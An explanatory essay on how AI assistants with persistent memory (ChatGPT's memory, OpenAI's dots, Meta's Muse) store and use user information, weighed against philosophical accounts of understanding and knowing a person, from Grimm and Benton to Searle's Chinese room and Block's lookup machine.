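# Do AI assistants that remember their users understand them? The concept, the evidence and the tests

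## How an assistant remembers a user, and what its makers claim

An AI assistant is a computer program that converses in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Since 2024, these assistants have begun to keep records of their users from one conversation to the next and use them to adapt their answers. The companies that sell them say the assistant knows you, learns what matters to you and understands your goals, as people might say of a friend or colleague. Whether that is true depends on what the software does, which is fairly easy to establish, but also on what words like "know" and "understand" mean, which is a hard question.

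### Why a language model keeps nothing by itself

An assistant writes its replies using a large language model (LLM), a type of neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function, in this case a very large one, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well how a text will continue, and then train it further to give useful replies. When a user types a message, the assistant passes the conversation so far to the model as one long input, called the prompt. The model computes a continuation, which the user reads as the answer.

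Nothing in this exchange changes the model's parameters. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls LLMs "static" because nobody can update their parameters fast enough to record what one person typed this morning. The model can use what the user wrote ten minutes ago only because those words are still in the prompt. When the user opens a new conversation, the prompt no longer contains the earlier messages, so even a year of daily chats has no effect on the first reply.

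Companies sometimes train later models on their users' conversations. Meta lets users opt out, according to *Introducing Muse*, the September 2026 announcement of its personal agent. But this training adjusts a single network that every customer shares, and it doesn't provide a way to reliably retrieve what a particular person typed a few days earlier.

### Four steps from a remark to a reply

Memory therefore has to come from outside the model. Engineers add a memory store, which keeps text or data about the user between conversations, and software that writes to it and reads from it. The store may be a plain list of sentences, a database or a graph of linked facts. Four steps connect it to the conversation. To see what each one does, suppose a user asks for a quick supper recipe late one evening and adds, "I worked until ten again."

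The first step is extraction. A program, often a second LLM with its own instructions, picks out what might be useful later from the conversation. It does not normally keep the whole transcript. From the supper conversation it might write "User often works late." That note is sensible, but it replaces "again" with "often" and leaves out the weariness, or perhaps pride, in the remark.

The next step is consolidation, in which the system compares the new note with those already stored, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes items of little use. Suppose the store contains "User is preparing for an audit in March" and "User asked for tips on falling asleep." The system might merge these into "User has a demanding job with long hours and sleeps badly." Merging can thus turn a passing complaint into a trait. The new note leaves out the audit, which explained the late nights and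 would end them, so it presents a fortnight's trouble as a lasting fact about the person. This can happen even when each operation shortens the text in a reasonable way, because qualifications are the easiest details to cut.

Some weeks later the user asks how to start learning the piano. In the retrieval step, the assistant selects items from the memory store that seem relevant to the request, and "demanding job with long hours" is a plausible match. In the last step, insertion, it places the selected text in the prompt beside the user's new message. The model then generates a reply from both, perhaps a plan of ten-minute sessions "since your evenings are short". The same process produces this reply whether the user still works until ten, and finds it considerate, or finished the audit long ago, and finds it slightly off.

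Hu and colleagues write the cycle in symbols. With $M_t$ for the store at time $t$, and leaving out an index for the agent, it runs:

$$M'_{t+1} = F(M_t, \phi_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = E(M'_{t+1})$$

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

Here $F$ is extraction from the material $\phi_t$ that the conversation yields, and $E$ is consolidation. $R$ is retrieval, given the current observation ($o_t$) and the task ($Q$). The policy $\pi$ is the model, which takes the retrieved text $m_t$ as one of its inputs and returns a response or action $a_t$. Not every system runs every step at every turn, and some retrieve only once, when a task begins. The last formula matters most for the question of understanding, because the user's past reaches the response only through $m_t$. If the earlier steps dropped the audit, the model cannot recover it unless the system also lets it search the old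 transcripts or the user brings the matter up again.

Personalisation means changing a response or action because of what the system holds about the user. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a practical sign of it, which is that the same task may produce different results for different users. They separate explicit preferences, which the user states ("I'm vegetarian"), from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour and context. The remark about ten o'clock belongs with the implicit kind because the user didn't ask for anything based on it, so anything the assistant does with it rests on a guess.

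They also describe a more ambitious component, the profile, which organises scattered signals into a picture of the user's traits and tastes. Such a picture, from which a system can infer new things about someone, is a user model. In comparing an agent's components, Xu and colleagues write that the purpose of profile modelling is to "establish user understanding". So engineers use the word "understanding" too, and they may mean little more by it than a well-maintained data structure.

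### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024. *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024) illustrated it with an allergy to avocados and a liking for meeting notes in bullet points. The feature launched that April under the name "saved memories". It wrote entries only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's own history of the feature, compares the system to "someone who took a few notes" and forgot everything else. Entries also went stale. This version would probably not have saved a remark like "I worked until ten again", since the remark contains no request to remember anything.

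On 10 April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats as well as the saved list. It does this through a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that synthesises a memory from many conversations without needing an instruction. Paying customers got the feature first, and a version reached free users that June.

*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes the result in unusual detail. Willison, a software developer, had first guessed that ChatGPT searched old conversations for relevant passages each time it answered. An investigation by Johann Rehberger pointed to a simpler method, in which the system kept a detailed summary of the user, updated it often, and inserted it at the start of every new chat. Of the four steps, this method relied almost entirely on extraction and consolidation. It involved hardly any retrieval, because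 the system inserted the same text whether the user wanted help with a database or a picture of a dog.

Willison then used a prompt that got ChatGPT to print the summary. It had four sections, covering the user's preferences about replies, past topics, "helpful user insights" and technical data. The technical data included the age of the account, the average length of his messages and a count of recent messages by "interaction quality", with 7% rated bad. One of the insights was "User is an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans." The evidence listed for it included conversations about pelican migration, but also pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. Willison does like pelicans ("I have other interests though!"), so the entry is not false. But it shows that ChatGPT inferred a trait from a real user's conversations and treated jokes and fiction as the same kind of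 evidence as sincere interest. Another entry recorded that he had explored the carbon footprint of orchestras, when he had looked into the emissions of an orchestra on tour only to compare them with those of training an LLM.

The summary also affected work where he did not want it. He uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume, and the resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT cited his earlier mentions of the town. A model's account of its own output is generally weak evidence, though this one fits the facts. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because his location was already available from previous chats. Still, after reading the whole dossier, he conceded that the system showed "quite good taste" in what it kept. He objected to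 losing control over what went into the prompt. With the old list, he could read each note and delete any that interfered.

The third version arrived in early June 2026, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026). It makes dreaming, which previously supplemented the saved list, the basis of the whole memory, and it rewrites entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, so that a request for take-out dinner again brings up restaurants near home. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, the success rate in such cases rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent in a year.

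A memory of a busy period at work is harder to update than one of a trip, however, because the busy period has no set end date. Unless the user mentions that work has calmed down, the system has no obvious moment to change "works long hours" to "worked long hours last spring".

The new version also gives users a page that summarises what it has stored about them, where they can correct or add details and set which topics ChatGPT should raise and when. This restores some of the control that Willison missed, but users now see a summary of the synthesised memories instead of the list of individual entries available in 2024.

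OpenAI evaluates the system on three abilities: carrying useful facts forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. In one of its practical examples, a diver asks what they need to add automatic flash to "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check what fits. With memory, it names a part based on the diver's camera, housing and flash units. This saves users from having to explain the same equipment repeatedly, a benefit we can explain without a theory of understanding.

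### Agents that read the mail and act

Two products from the autumn of 2026 give the same kind of system access to far more than conversation. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, suggests thinking of it as a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. Each dot also runs on its own computer in the cloud, and OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch page, says it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots were at first limited to Pro subscribers, but OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that a separate feature called Wallet lets Plus users in the US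 complete purchases inside ChatGPT once they approve them.

In one of the makers' examples, a dot notices that the price of a television its user bought some weeks ago has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and prepares a refund request. In another, Muse turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, proposes a menu for a dinner party and accounts for friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations.

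The user who worked until ten would no longer need to mention it, because the times on sent emails would show it. A wrong inference can also now lead to a wrong action as well as an ill-judged phrase. An agent that has recorded that someone works long hours might turn down an evening invitation or move a dentist's appointment on their behalf. Both companies have added checks. Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and accepts instructions to "forget" particular things. Dots ask for approval at similar points. These checks catch actions the user would refuse, but are less suited to catching a suggestion the agent never made because it had drawn a wrong conclusion.

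### The makers' words

The companies mostly describe all this in warmer terms than record-keeping and search. OpenAI presents memory as central to making ChatGPT more useful, by which it means "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises assistants that "learn what matters to you" and get things done "your way". One heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* is "Dots are an extension of you", and the Japanese edition adds that a dot comes to learn its user's way of thinking. Meta says Muse "remembers what matters to a person" and can act on details the person mentioned only once.

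Executives go further, though they tend to speak of the future. Simo, writing as OpenAI's head of applications in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, says the real breakthrough comes when assistants "understand your goals" and help without a prompt. She compares them to the human assistants of the wealthy, who understand their employers' preferences and anticipate their needs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicts in an August 2026 essay that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

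These claims differ in strength. A system that stores a fact and later puts it back in the prompt can fairly be said to "remember" it. "Remembers what matters" is a stronger claim, because the system selects what may be useful in later tasks, which may not be what the person cares about most. "Knows you" and "understands you" are stronger still, though it is unclear by how much.

A company that tells the late worker "your assistant knows you" might mean only that the assistant can reproduce the fact about the late nights. It might mean that the assistant can predict whether this user would take a call on a Sunday better than a guess from age and occupation would. It might mean that the assistant is tactful, and mentions the late nights when the user is planning an exercise routine but not when the user asks for a birthday poem. A more demanding claim is that the assistant can say why the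 user stays so late, whether from fear of a manager or love of the work, and what would change once the audit was over. Some people will also hear a promise that the assistant knows them as a colleague does who has sat through those evenings too. A system could do the first of these and fail at all the others, so the company's claim cannot be tested until it is clear which meaning is intended.

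## What it is to understand a person

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. We learn many facts this way, one at a time. Understanding seems harder to gain, and it concerns things with connected parts, such as an engine or a civil war. Even to understand a spilled cup of coffee, someone has to connect it with the knee that knocked the table. The contrast is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars now think that *episteme*, a Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding" in Plato and Aristotle.

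### Facts and the connections between them

The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that understanding a subject means grasping the "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information about it. Knowing more facts about a subject therefore doesn't necessarily mean understanding it better. Grimm (2017) observes in *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue* that a person can know a lot about cricket without really understanding it.

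Grimm's main example is a girl of eight who sees a man fill a balloon with helium and let it go. She is amazed when it rises, and wonders whether the colour, the time of day or the man made the difference. After watching more balloons, she rules these out and settles on the gas. She now understands a little, so she can say that a red balloon she has never seen would rise too, and that an empty one would not. If she later learns that helium rises because it is lighter than air, she can work out that hydrogen would also do. Her understanding grows as she becomes able to answer more questions of the form "What if things had been different?" The philosopher Robert Nozick had the same idea when he wrote that understanding places a thing in a "network of possibility", which includes its connections to things that never happened.

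Suppose the user who works until ten is called Ruth. That Ruth works late is a single fact about her. Someone who also knows that the March audit keeps her at the office can infer that she will be home earlier in April, that extra help would let her leave work sooner, and that a faster train would not. Grimm describes mental maps of this kind as "mobile", because a change in one part carries through to the others.

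Philosophers disagree about whether understanding takes any special ability. Kareem Khalifa thinks that it amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are ordinary. Alison Hills thinks it takes more. She argues that a person who accepts on someone else's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy may still have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. That person would lack "cognitive control", the ability to draw further conclusions from the relationship. The what-if questions are a good test of understanding on either view, because a person who can repeat an explanation but cannot apply it to a changed case has given poor evidence of having grasped it.

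The connections also have to be real. Ruth's late nights, bad sleep and untaken holidays fit together as signs of a woman who cannot stop working. That picture is coherent and gives an answer to every what-if question, but its answer about April is wrong. Some philosophers of science accept that a deliberate simplification, like a frictionless plane in physics, can help us understand. A useful picture of Ruth may therefore leave out a great deal, but it has to be right about which things in her life depend on which others.

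A wrong picture can feel just as illuminating as a right one. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists have the feeling, and so do the many people who wrongly believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle. Someone can also master a correct explanation without having the feeling. De Regt is writing about the person who understands, but his point also applies to the person being understood. Ruth may feel understood by a stranger who has made a lucky guess, and misread by a sister who is exactly right about her.

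### Reasons as the person sees them

Unlike a balloon, which has no view of why it rises, Ruth has a view of why she stays late. A philosophical tradition running from Giambattista Vico in the eighteenth century to R. G. Collingwood in the twentieth holds that this difference matters, and that one kind of understanding of people comes only from reconstructing their point of view.

To show what an outside view might miss, Grimm imagines a traveller from a distant part of the universe who studies a human being. The traveller works out how the person's beliefs, desires and fears depend on one another, and so why he does one thing rather than another. The person might still complain that the traveller doesn't "really" understand him. Grimm suggests that the traveller lacks a sense of what it is like to be this person. By this Grimm means the ability to imagine caring about things as the person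 does, with his worries and hopes, more than the felt quality of an experience, such as the taste of vanilla.

In 2016 Grimm made a stronger proposal, which Morales-Carbonell (2021) sets out and criticises in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*. Grimm distinguishes grasping a structure, such as how scissors work, from taking something to be good, which means seeing another person's goal as worth wanting. Suppose a man devotes himself to collecting saucers of mud. An observer could simulate his desires and correctly predict what he will do next, yet remain "perplexed by the whole project".

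Morales-Carbonell doubts that the two kinds of understanding are so separate. Whether something is desirable depends on the thing, the person and the situation. To judge whether Sven could want chocolate, we can consider what he has eaten before, consider what his sister likes if the two are similar, or imagine him eating some. We judge what we ourselves could want in much the same ways. In each case we work out how a desire depends on its circumstances, so much of what Grimm calls "taking to be good" is itself a grasp of structure. Morales-Carbonell allows one exception, which is that when we imagine ourselves in someone's position, we may find that we want what they want without having reasoned our way to it. He thinks this is valuable but is not persuaded that understanding others requires it.

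The criticism seems largely right about the mud. If the observer learned that the mud in each saucer came from a river near a village the collector had to leave as a boy, the project would stop being baffling because of that one extra connection. A rich enough map of someone's life might then supply most of what the traveller seemed to lack.

In *Being Understood*, Dishaw (2024) objects to Grimm for a different reason, arguing that if understanding people required us to share their view of what is good, we could never understand anyone with whom we deeply disagreed, or even some people who disagree with themselves. Dishaw describes a young scholar who has concluded that he ought to spend June with his family but still hasn't made up his mind, because he keeps thinking of the work he could get done. He doesn't believe the work justifies his dithering. An older mentor, who no longer thinks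 professional success so important but remembers its pull, can understand him perfectly well. On Dishaw's account, the mentor sees the scholar's reasons as good ones in the way we see a half-submerged stick as bent while knowing it is straight.

Philosophers call these motivating reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an action in the person's own eyes. Dishaw separates them from other causes with the story of Ava, who has decided to leave her job after twenty years. She tells her spouse, Mia, that the work has become dull and that she fears she is making no difference in the world. In one version, Mia says "Noted" and believes every word, and Ava feels as alone as before. In another, Mia says she totally gets it: Ava is having a mid-life crisis, and people of her age often report less satisfaction and make some big change. Suppose this is true, and Mia could also say quite accurately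 whether Ava would have resigned after ten years, or if she had been single, or in summer rather than winter. Mia can then answer what-if questions at least as well as the girl with the balloon. But none of this played any part in Ava's reasoning, so Ava could fairly say that Mia doesn't understand her, even though Mia has explained her decision.

People can be wrong about themselves, however. Critics of the inside view have pointed out that we easily project our own concerns onto others, and that a person's own perspective can hide what really drives them, such as an unacknowledged motive or social pressure. Ruth may say she stays late because she is thorough, when in fact she has been afraid of her manager since a bad review. Jürgen Habermas proposed moving back and forth between a person's own perspective and the structures around it, and something like that seems right for Ruth. Someone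 who understands her well knows both why she thinks she stays late and what else keeps her there, and does not confuse the two.

By that standard, few people understand anyone completely. The novelist Flannery O'Connor wrote in a letter, "I love a lot of people, but understand none of them." Grimm answers that full understanding may be beyond us, but that understanding comes in degrees. How much is enough depends on the purpose. A colleague who wants to swap shifts with Ruth needs to know when the audit ends and little else. If she and her husband are deciding whether to move to another city, he needs to know what the work means to her. Saying that someone understands Ruth without giving the purpose leaves open how much they need to understand.

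### Knowing someone personally

One can grasp a person's reasons without having met them. English uses "know" for both facts and acquaintances, but Spanish has separate verbs, *saber* and *conocer*, as does German, *wissen* and *kennen*. Benton argues in *Epistemology Personalized* that the two verbs refer to different relations, and offers a test that works in English too. If Mark knows Sue personally, and Sue is the head of the department, then Mark knows the head of the department, even if he has no idea that she holds the post. But if Mark merely knows who Sue is, it doesn't follow that he knows who the head of the department is. Unlike knowledge of facts about a person, then, acquaintance doesn't depend on how the person is described.

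Benton distinguishes three grades of involvement with another person. In the first, we learn facts about someone without first-hand experience of them, usually from other people or a newspaper. In the second, we learn by perceiving the person, face to face or through a recording, and may come to know things like their laugh as well as their job. In the third, we treat the person as a "you" by offering them some of our own thoughts, words, attitudes or emotions and attending to what they offer in return. In Benton's example, Juan and Julia have sat on the same large committee for years. They know each other's names and roles and have heard each other make suggestions, but they have never exchanged a word. They have plenty of knowledge from the first two grades, yet we would not say that they know each other.

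From this Benton derives a condition that he calls Encounter. For one person, S, to know another, R, three things must be true:

- (i) the contact between them has been reciprocal, with effects running both ways;
- (ii) S has treated R as a "you";
- (iii) R has done the same for S.

Each clause rules out a different case. Suppose Maud and Jim, who have never met, happen to write to each other, and both letters get lost. Each has addressed the other as a "you", which satisfies (ii) and (iii), but nothing has passed between them, so (i) is not met. A stalker who watches from a distance does not meet (ii), because he studies his target without addressing her. An admirer whose letters a film star reads and ignores meets (ii) but not (iii). The contact need not be face to face, so pen pals can know each other. Benton claims only that these conditions are necessary, and suspects that nobody will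 find a set that is also sufficient.

Benton also holds that the relation is symmetrical, so you know someone only if they know you, though perhaps much less well. This explains why we say that we *knew* someone who has died, but that we still *know* that they loved cats. In his more recent *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, he adds that knowing someone does not depend on knowing any particular fact about them. Not everyone accepts that the relation is a form of knowledge. Katalin Farkas, whom he quotes, thinks it should be studied with social and emotional relationships rather than as part of epistemology.

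*Second person knowledge and reciprocal interaction* (Pruss, 2026) uses a thought experiment to argue against the demand for reciprocal contact. Alice and Bob live on Earth and have never interacted. A distant Twin Earth has, by chance, had exactly the same history as ours. One day Bob is moved there without noticing, and a robot that looks like him takes his place on Earth. Another robot replaces Alice's double on Twin Earth. Both robots run unintelligent software that produces random but human-looking behaviour. Alice then seems to become friends with the robot Bob, and the real Bob with the robot Alice. By a further coincidence, each robot behaves exactly as the real person is behaving on the other planet. Finally, Alice and Bob learn the whole story and see photographs of each other.

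Alice now knows how the real Bob responded to words and actions identical to her own. She seems to know as much about him as she would after a real friendship, though they have had no reciprocal contact. Pruss considers three verdicts. They may know each other, in which case the reciprocity condition is false. They may not know each other, but still have everything that makes such knowledge valuable as knowledge. Or interaction may contribute something that is hard to identify. Pruss thinks the demand for reciprocity is mistaken.

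The second verdict looks the most plausible. Suppose that Alice had promised the robot Bob to help him move house, and that the real Bob had heard the same promise from the robot Alice. Alice does not seem to have promised the real Bob anything. Once they learned the truth, she might offer to help, but he could not reproach her for breaking her word if she didn't. Dealing with a person gives us information, which we might in principle get some other way, but it also creates a history in which each party can hold the other to things. In Pruss's story, Alice and Bob have the information but not the history. So Benton is right that something is missing between them, but the story also gives some support to Farkas's doubt that the missing thing is knowledge.

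### Five claims and the evidence for each

These accounts help separate the five things a company might mean by "your assistant knows you". People we might ordinarily describe as understanding someone can meet only some of the five.

The least demanding is *recall*, the assistant's ability to reproduce facts the user has disclosed. Testers can check it by asking about things the user said, including things the user later corrected, and comparing the answers with the original conversations. They should also ask about something that never came up, to see whether the assistant invents an answer. A therapist who takes over a retiring colleague's patient and reads good notes before their first session can name the patient's brother and give the year of the patient's divorce. But if someone asks her whether the patient would go to his brother's second wedding, she may do little better than guess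 what any divorced man of fifty with a difficult brother would do.

*Individual prediction* means anticipating a person's answers or choices better than one could from knowing what kind of person they are. If nine in ten people of Ruth's age and education would refuse a work call on a Sunday, correctly predicting that she will refuse shows almost no knowledge of Ruth in particular. The assistant has to predict choices it has not seen, and do so more accurately than a demographic baseline, the score reached from traits such as age, sex, education and country alone. A reader commenting on Pruss's post proposed that knowing Steve may largely be the ability to judge new questions about him, such as whether he would like a certain birthday present, and that one could acquire this ability by hearing the right stories. If so, individual prediction does not require acquaintance.

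Understanding a person does not require much recall either. An old friend whose memory is failing may have forgotten the names of a man's children and the town where they all once lived, yet still know at once which of two jackets he would choose. Her sense of him has outlasted many of the facts she formed it from, and a test of facts alone would miss it.

Someone can also predict a person well and use that knowledge badly. A stalker with a complete file knows when his target leaves the gym and which way she walks home, and may predict her week better than her sister could. On the day her father goes into hospital, which she has mentioned to nobody, he sends her a sympathetic card. Everything in it is true, but receiving it terrifies her. He lacks *apt use*, which is applying a remembered fact when it bears on the matter and leaving it out when it does not. A trusted friend, as Benton describes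 one, stays aware of our sensitivities and takes care around them, but also knows when to challenge us. A test of apt use must include occasions when the fact should change the answer and occasions when it should not, so that an assistant cannot pass by bringing up everything it remembers or by never using its memory.

We should judge whether a remark is apt, or "bears on the matter", by the question the user is trying to settle and the user's interests in settling it. Otherwise skilled manipulation would count as a success. For example, a swindler who has studied a widow closely might mention how much her late husband loved the sea when she hesitates over buying shares in a marina. The remark serves his purposes, but it has no bearing on whether the investment is sound, which is what she is trying to decide.

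A person can be tactful without knowing why tact is needed. The new therapist's notes may include the instruction "Do not raise the brother unless he does." She can follow it perfectly without knowing the reason for it, but then she will not know whether it still applies if the brother dies. Knowing that requires *grasp of reasons*, the ability to say why the user thinks or acts as they do, and what would change if circumstances changed.

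Both parts of that definition matter, because Mia could manage much of the second without the first. A good test therefore begins by asking the assistant for the user's reasons and having the user judge whether they recognise them as their own. It then changes one of those reasons while keeping the person's age and situation the same. For example, the assistant could be asked whether Ava would stay if her employer moved her to work she thought worthwhile. Someone who has grasped her reasons has grounds to expect that she might, while someone relying on the theory of a mid-life crisis has no particular grounds to expect it. The user's agreement is not enough by itself, since people may recognise themselves most readily in a flattering explanation, but it can be checked against what they do when circumstances change.

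The swindler could do very well on this test. He knows that the widow wants to do something her husband would have been proud of, so he knows which offer would tempt her and which would put her off. Someone can grasp a person's reasons without wishing them well. Grimm distinguishes understanding a person from being "an understanding person", someone who is slow to condemn and looks for extenuating circumstances. A customer who reads that an assistant "understands you" may well take this as a promise of kindness, but none of the evidence described so far would show that the assistant is kind.

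A biographer can understand a person's reasons deeply without ever having met him. If her subject died before she was born, she can still use his letters and diaries to explain why he broke with his publisher and what might have persuaded him to stay. Readers can also understand people they have never met. In *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, O'Brien draws on the literary non-fiction of Svetlana Alexievich and argues that to gain one kind of understanding of the people in it, a reader must rationally evaluate their reasons and actions. But Benton says that however much the biographer learns, she does not know her subject personally, because none of the three clauses of Encounter is satisfied.

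She lacks *interpersonal knowledge*, which is knowing someone through mutual dealings. This can be present when most other parts of understanding are missing, so it is not the highest level of understanding. Benton describes a conman, Conrad, who has lied to Beatrice throughout their many meetings. Most of what she believes about him is false, so her predictions about him would often fail and her account of his reasons would be wrong. Benton maintains that she still knows him, since he is the man she has been dealing with. The new therapist begins to know her patient in this thin sense within minutes of first talking to him, long before she could predict what he will do.

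The friend with the failing memory still knows the man with the jackets, as long as she keeps some knowledge of him. Benton's principle of symmetry implies that if she lost all of it, he would no longer know her either. Yet a son who visits his mother in a care home may say that he knows her but she no longer knows him, and most people would see nothing wrong with the sentence. Benton (2018) notes in *God and Interpersonal Knowledge* that some theorists may prefer to let one person know another without being known in return, though he finds that implausible. If knowing can run in one direction, a user might know an assistant without being known by it, or the reverse.

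No score could establish interpersonal knowledge. The evidence would be a history in which each party addressed the other and responded to what the other offered, and a transcript can show much of that. But Benton, who assumes that a bot is not a person, imagines someone who has chatted online for weeks with a new acquaintance and begins to suspect that it is a bot. He thinks this person should suspend judgement about whether they know anybody there. If the two later meet and the acquaintance turns out to be human, they can rightly say that they had known each other for much of that time. The messages would be the same in either case. Whether they amount to one person knowing another depends on whether the other party has thoughts or attitudes to offer, and philosophers dispute whether a language model does.

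## Arguments that a language model can only imitate understanding, and the replies

Some philosophers and linguists think that good answers could never show that an assistant understands its user, because a program that processes text is not the kind of thing that can understand anyone. Four arguments for this view have shaped the debate. All four predate ChatGPT's memory feature, and a record of the user is much more relevant to some than to others.

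### Searle's room and the filing cabinet

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. People outside push in slips of paper covered in characters. Searle finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and pushes them back. The slips are questions, though he doesn't know it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

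1. A computer running a program does what Searle does in the room, which is to manipulate symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Searle could follow the rules perfectly without understanding a word of Chinese.
3. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand it.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

A language model's rules come from training rather than being written by hand, but premise 1 still seems to apply, because a person could do the model's arithmetic on paper. A small model with seven billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each fragment of a word it produces, which would take a person more than four centuries at one a second. This should make us a little less sure of premise 2, or at least less sure that nothing in the room understands. Our confidence comes from picturing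 a man with some cards, and we cannot really picture a calculation this long.

Most critics attack premise 3. They argue that Searle is only one part of the room, and that no single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Perhaps the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his honest report, in English, that he doesn't understand Chinese is weak evidence about whatever produces the Chinese answers. Those answers might describe a childhood in Chengdu that Searle has never heard of. The thought experiment shows that whoever carries out the rules need not understand, but it leaves open whether anything else does.

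An assistant with a memory store looks like a literal version of Searle's room. Suppose the room has a filing cabinet with a drawer for Ruth, the user who works until ten. Searle follows one rule for copying certain shapes from her slips onto a card, and another for fetching the card when certain other shapes arrive. His next reply mentions her late nights, but he has no idea that she exists. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that may do more than copy. They may transform what they have stored, or compute over it, anew for each request, so the text that reaches the model need not match any stored record. Searle could still do all of this by following more rules.

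The cabinet does add a causal link to Ruth that the original room lacked. Her card exists because she wrote to the room, and it changes if she writes that the audit is over. On some theories of meaning, this link is what makes the card about Ruth and not some other woman who works late. Searle considered a similar proposal, in which engineers attach cameras and motors to the room, and replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. That reply works equally well for the card. A cloakroom ticket has a causal link to one particular coat, and the attendant will correct it if it is wrong, but the ticket understands nothing about coats. Memory and correction may settle whom a file is about, but they leave Searle's argument roughly as strong or weak as before.

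### Block's table and the appeal to reliability

Other writers think we should stop asking what is inside the room. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that statistics do amount to understanding, in any sense we could test. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, treats this as one version of a broader view that understanding is reliable communication, which depends on whether one party can expect the other to respond in a certain way. On this view, if an assistant always responded to Ruth as someone who understood her would, there would be nothing more to find out about whether it understood her.

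People treat one another much like this. In Moore's example, Alisha messages Bowen that she is unhappy, and he writes back, "Why aren't you happy?" She doesn't need to look inside his head to check that he understood. However, a very simple program could have sent Bowen's reply. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, played a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. Bonard (2024) explains in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* that ELIZA looked for keywords and returned stock phrases, so that "mother" might produce "Tell me more about your family". When it found no keyword, it went back to something the user had said earlier, so rules for bringing up a user's past have existed for about sixty years.

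ELIZA soon gives itself away in a longer conversation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that never would:

1. There is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour, so programmers could in principle store every one in which the second party replies sensibly.
2. A machine could then converse for an hour by looking up the conversation so far and typing the next stored reply.
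3. This machine would understand nothing. The only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers who compiled the list.
4. Therefore an hour of sensible replies is not enough for understanding, which depends partly on how the replies come about.

Premise 1 is true only in principle. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are $20{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{430}$, possible strings of a hundred words, whereas the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if almost all those strings are nonsense, nobody could store the rest. Block knew this, but he needed only the possibility of such a machine to show that behaving well and understanding are different things, and I think he succeeds in showing that.

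But his argument doesn't show that language models resemble the machine. They have far too few parameters to store a reply to everything people ask them, so they must work out many of their answers, although they also repeat some passages from their training text. A defender of the reliability view can therefore say that wide-ranging competence is good evidence of understanding in any machine that people could build.

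That defence weakens when the test is narrow, and tests of memory often are. An assistant could easily answer forty questions about forty facts Ruth has told it by using a list. Adding her history to Block's machine would only make the entries it looks up longer. What-if questions are harder to answer from a list. If twenty facts about Ruth's life could each have been different, there are more than a million combinations to ask about, and an assistant that could handle a random sample of them would need some way of working out how one fact depends on another.

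Moore accepts that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding but argues that understanding also depends on a system's internal states. On his account, a system understands a remark if the remark produces in it an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. Someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question. A thermostat has an internal state that stands for the temperature, but that state has little in common with a person's sense of being cold. Since similarity comes in degrees, so does understanding, and in 2022 Moore concluded that language models understood parts of human language but not in the way people do. He advised against saying without qualification that they "understand", because listeners would assume a likeness to human minds that nobody had checked.

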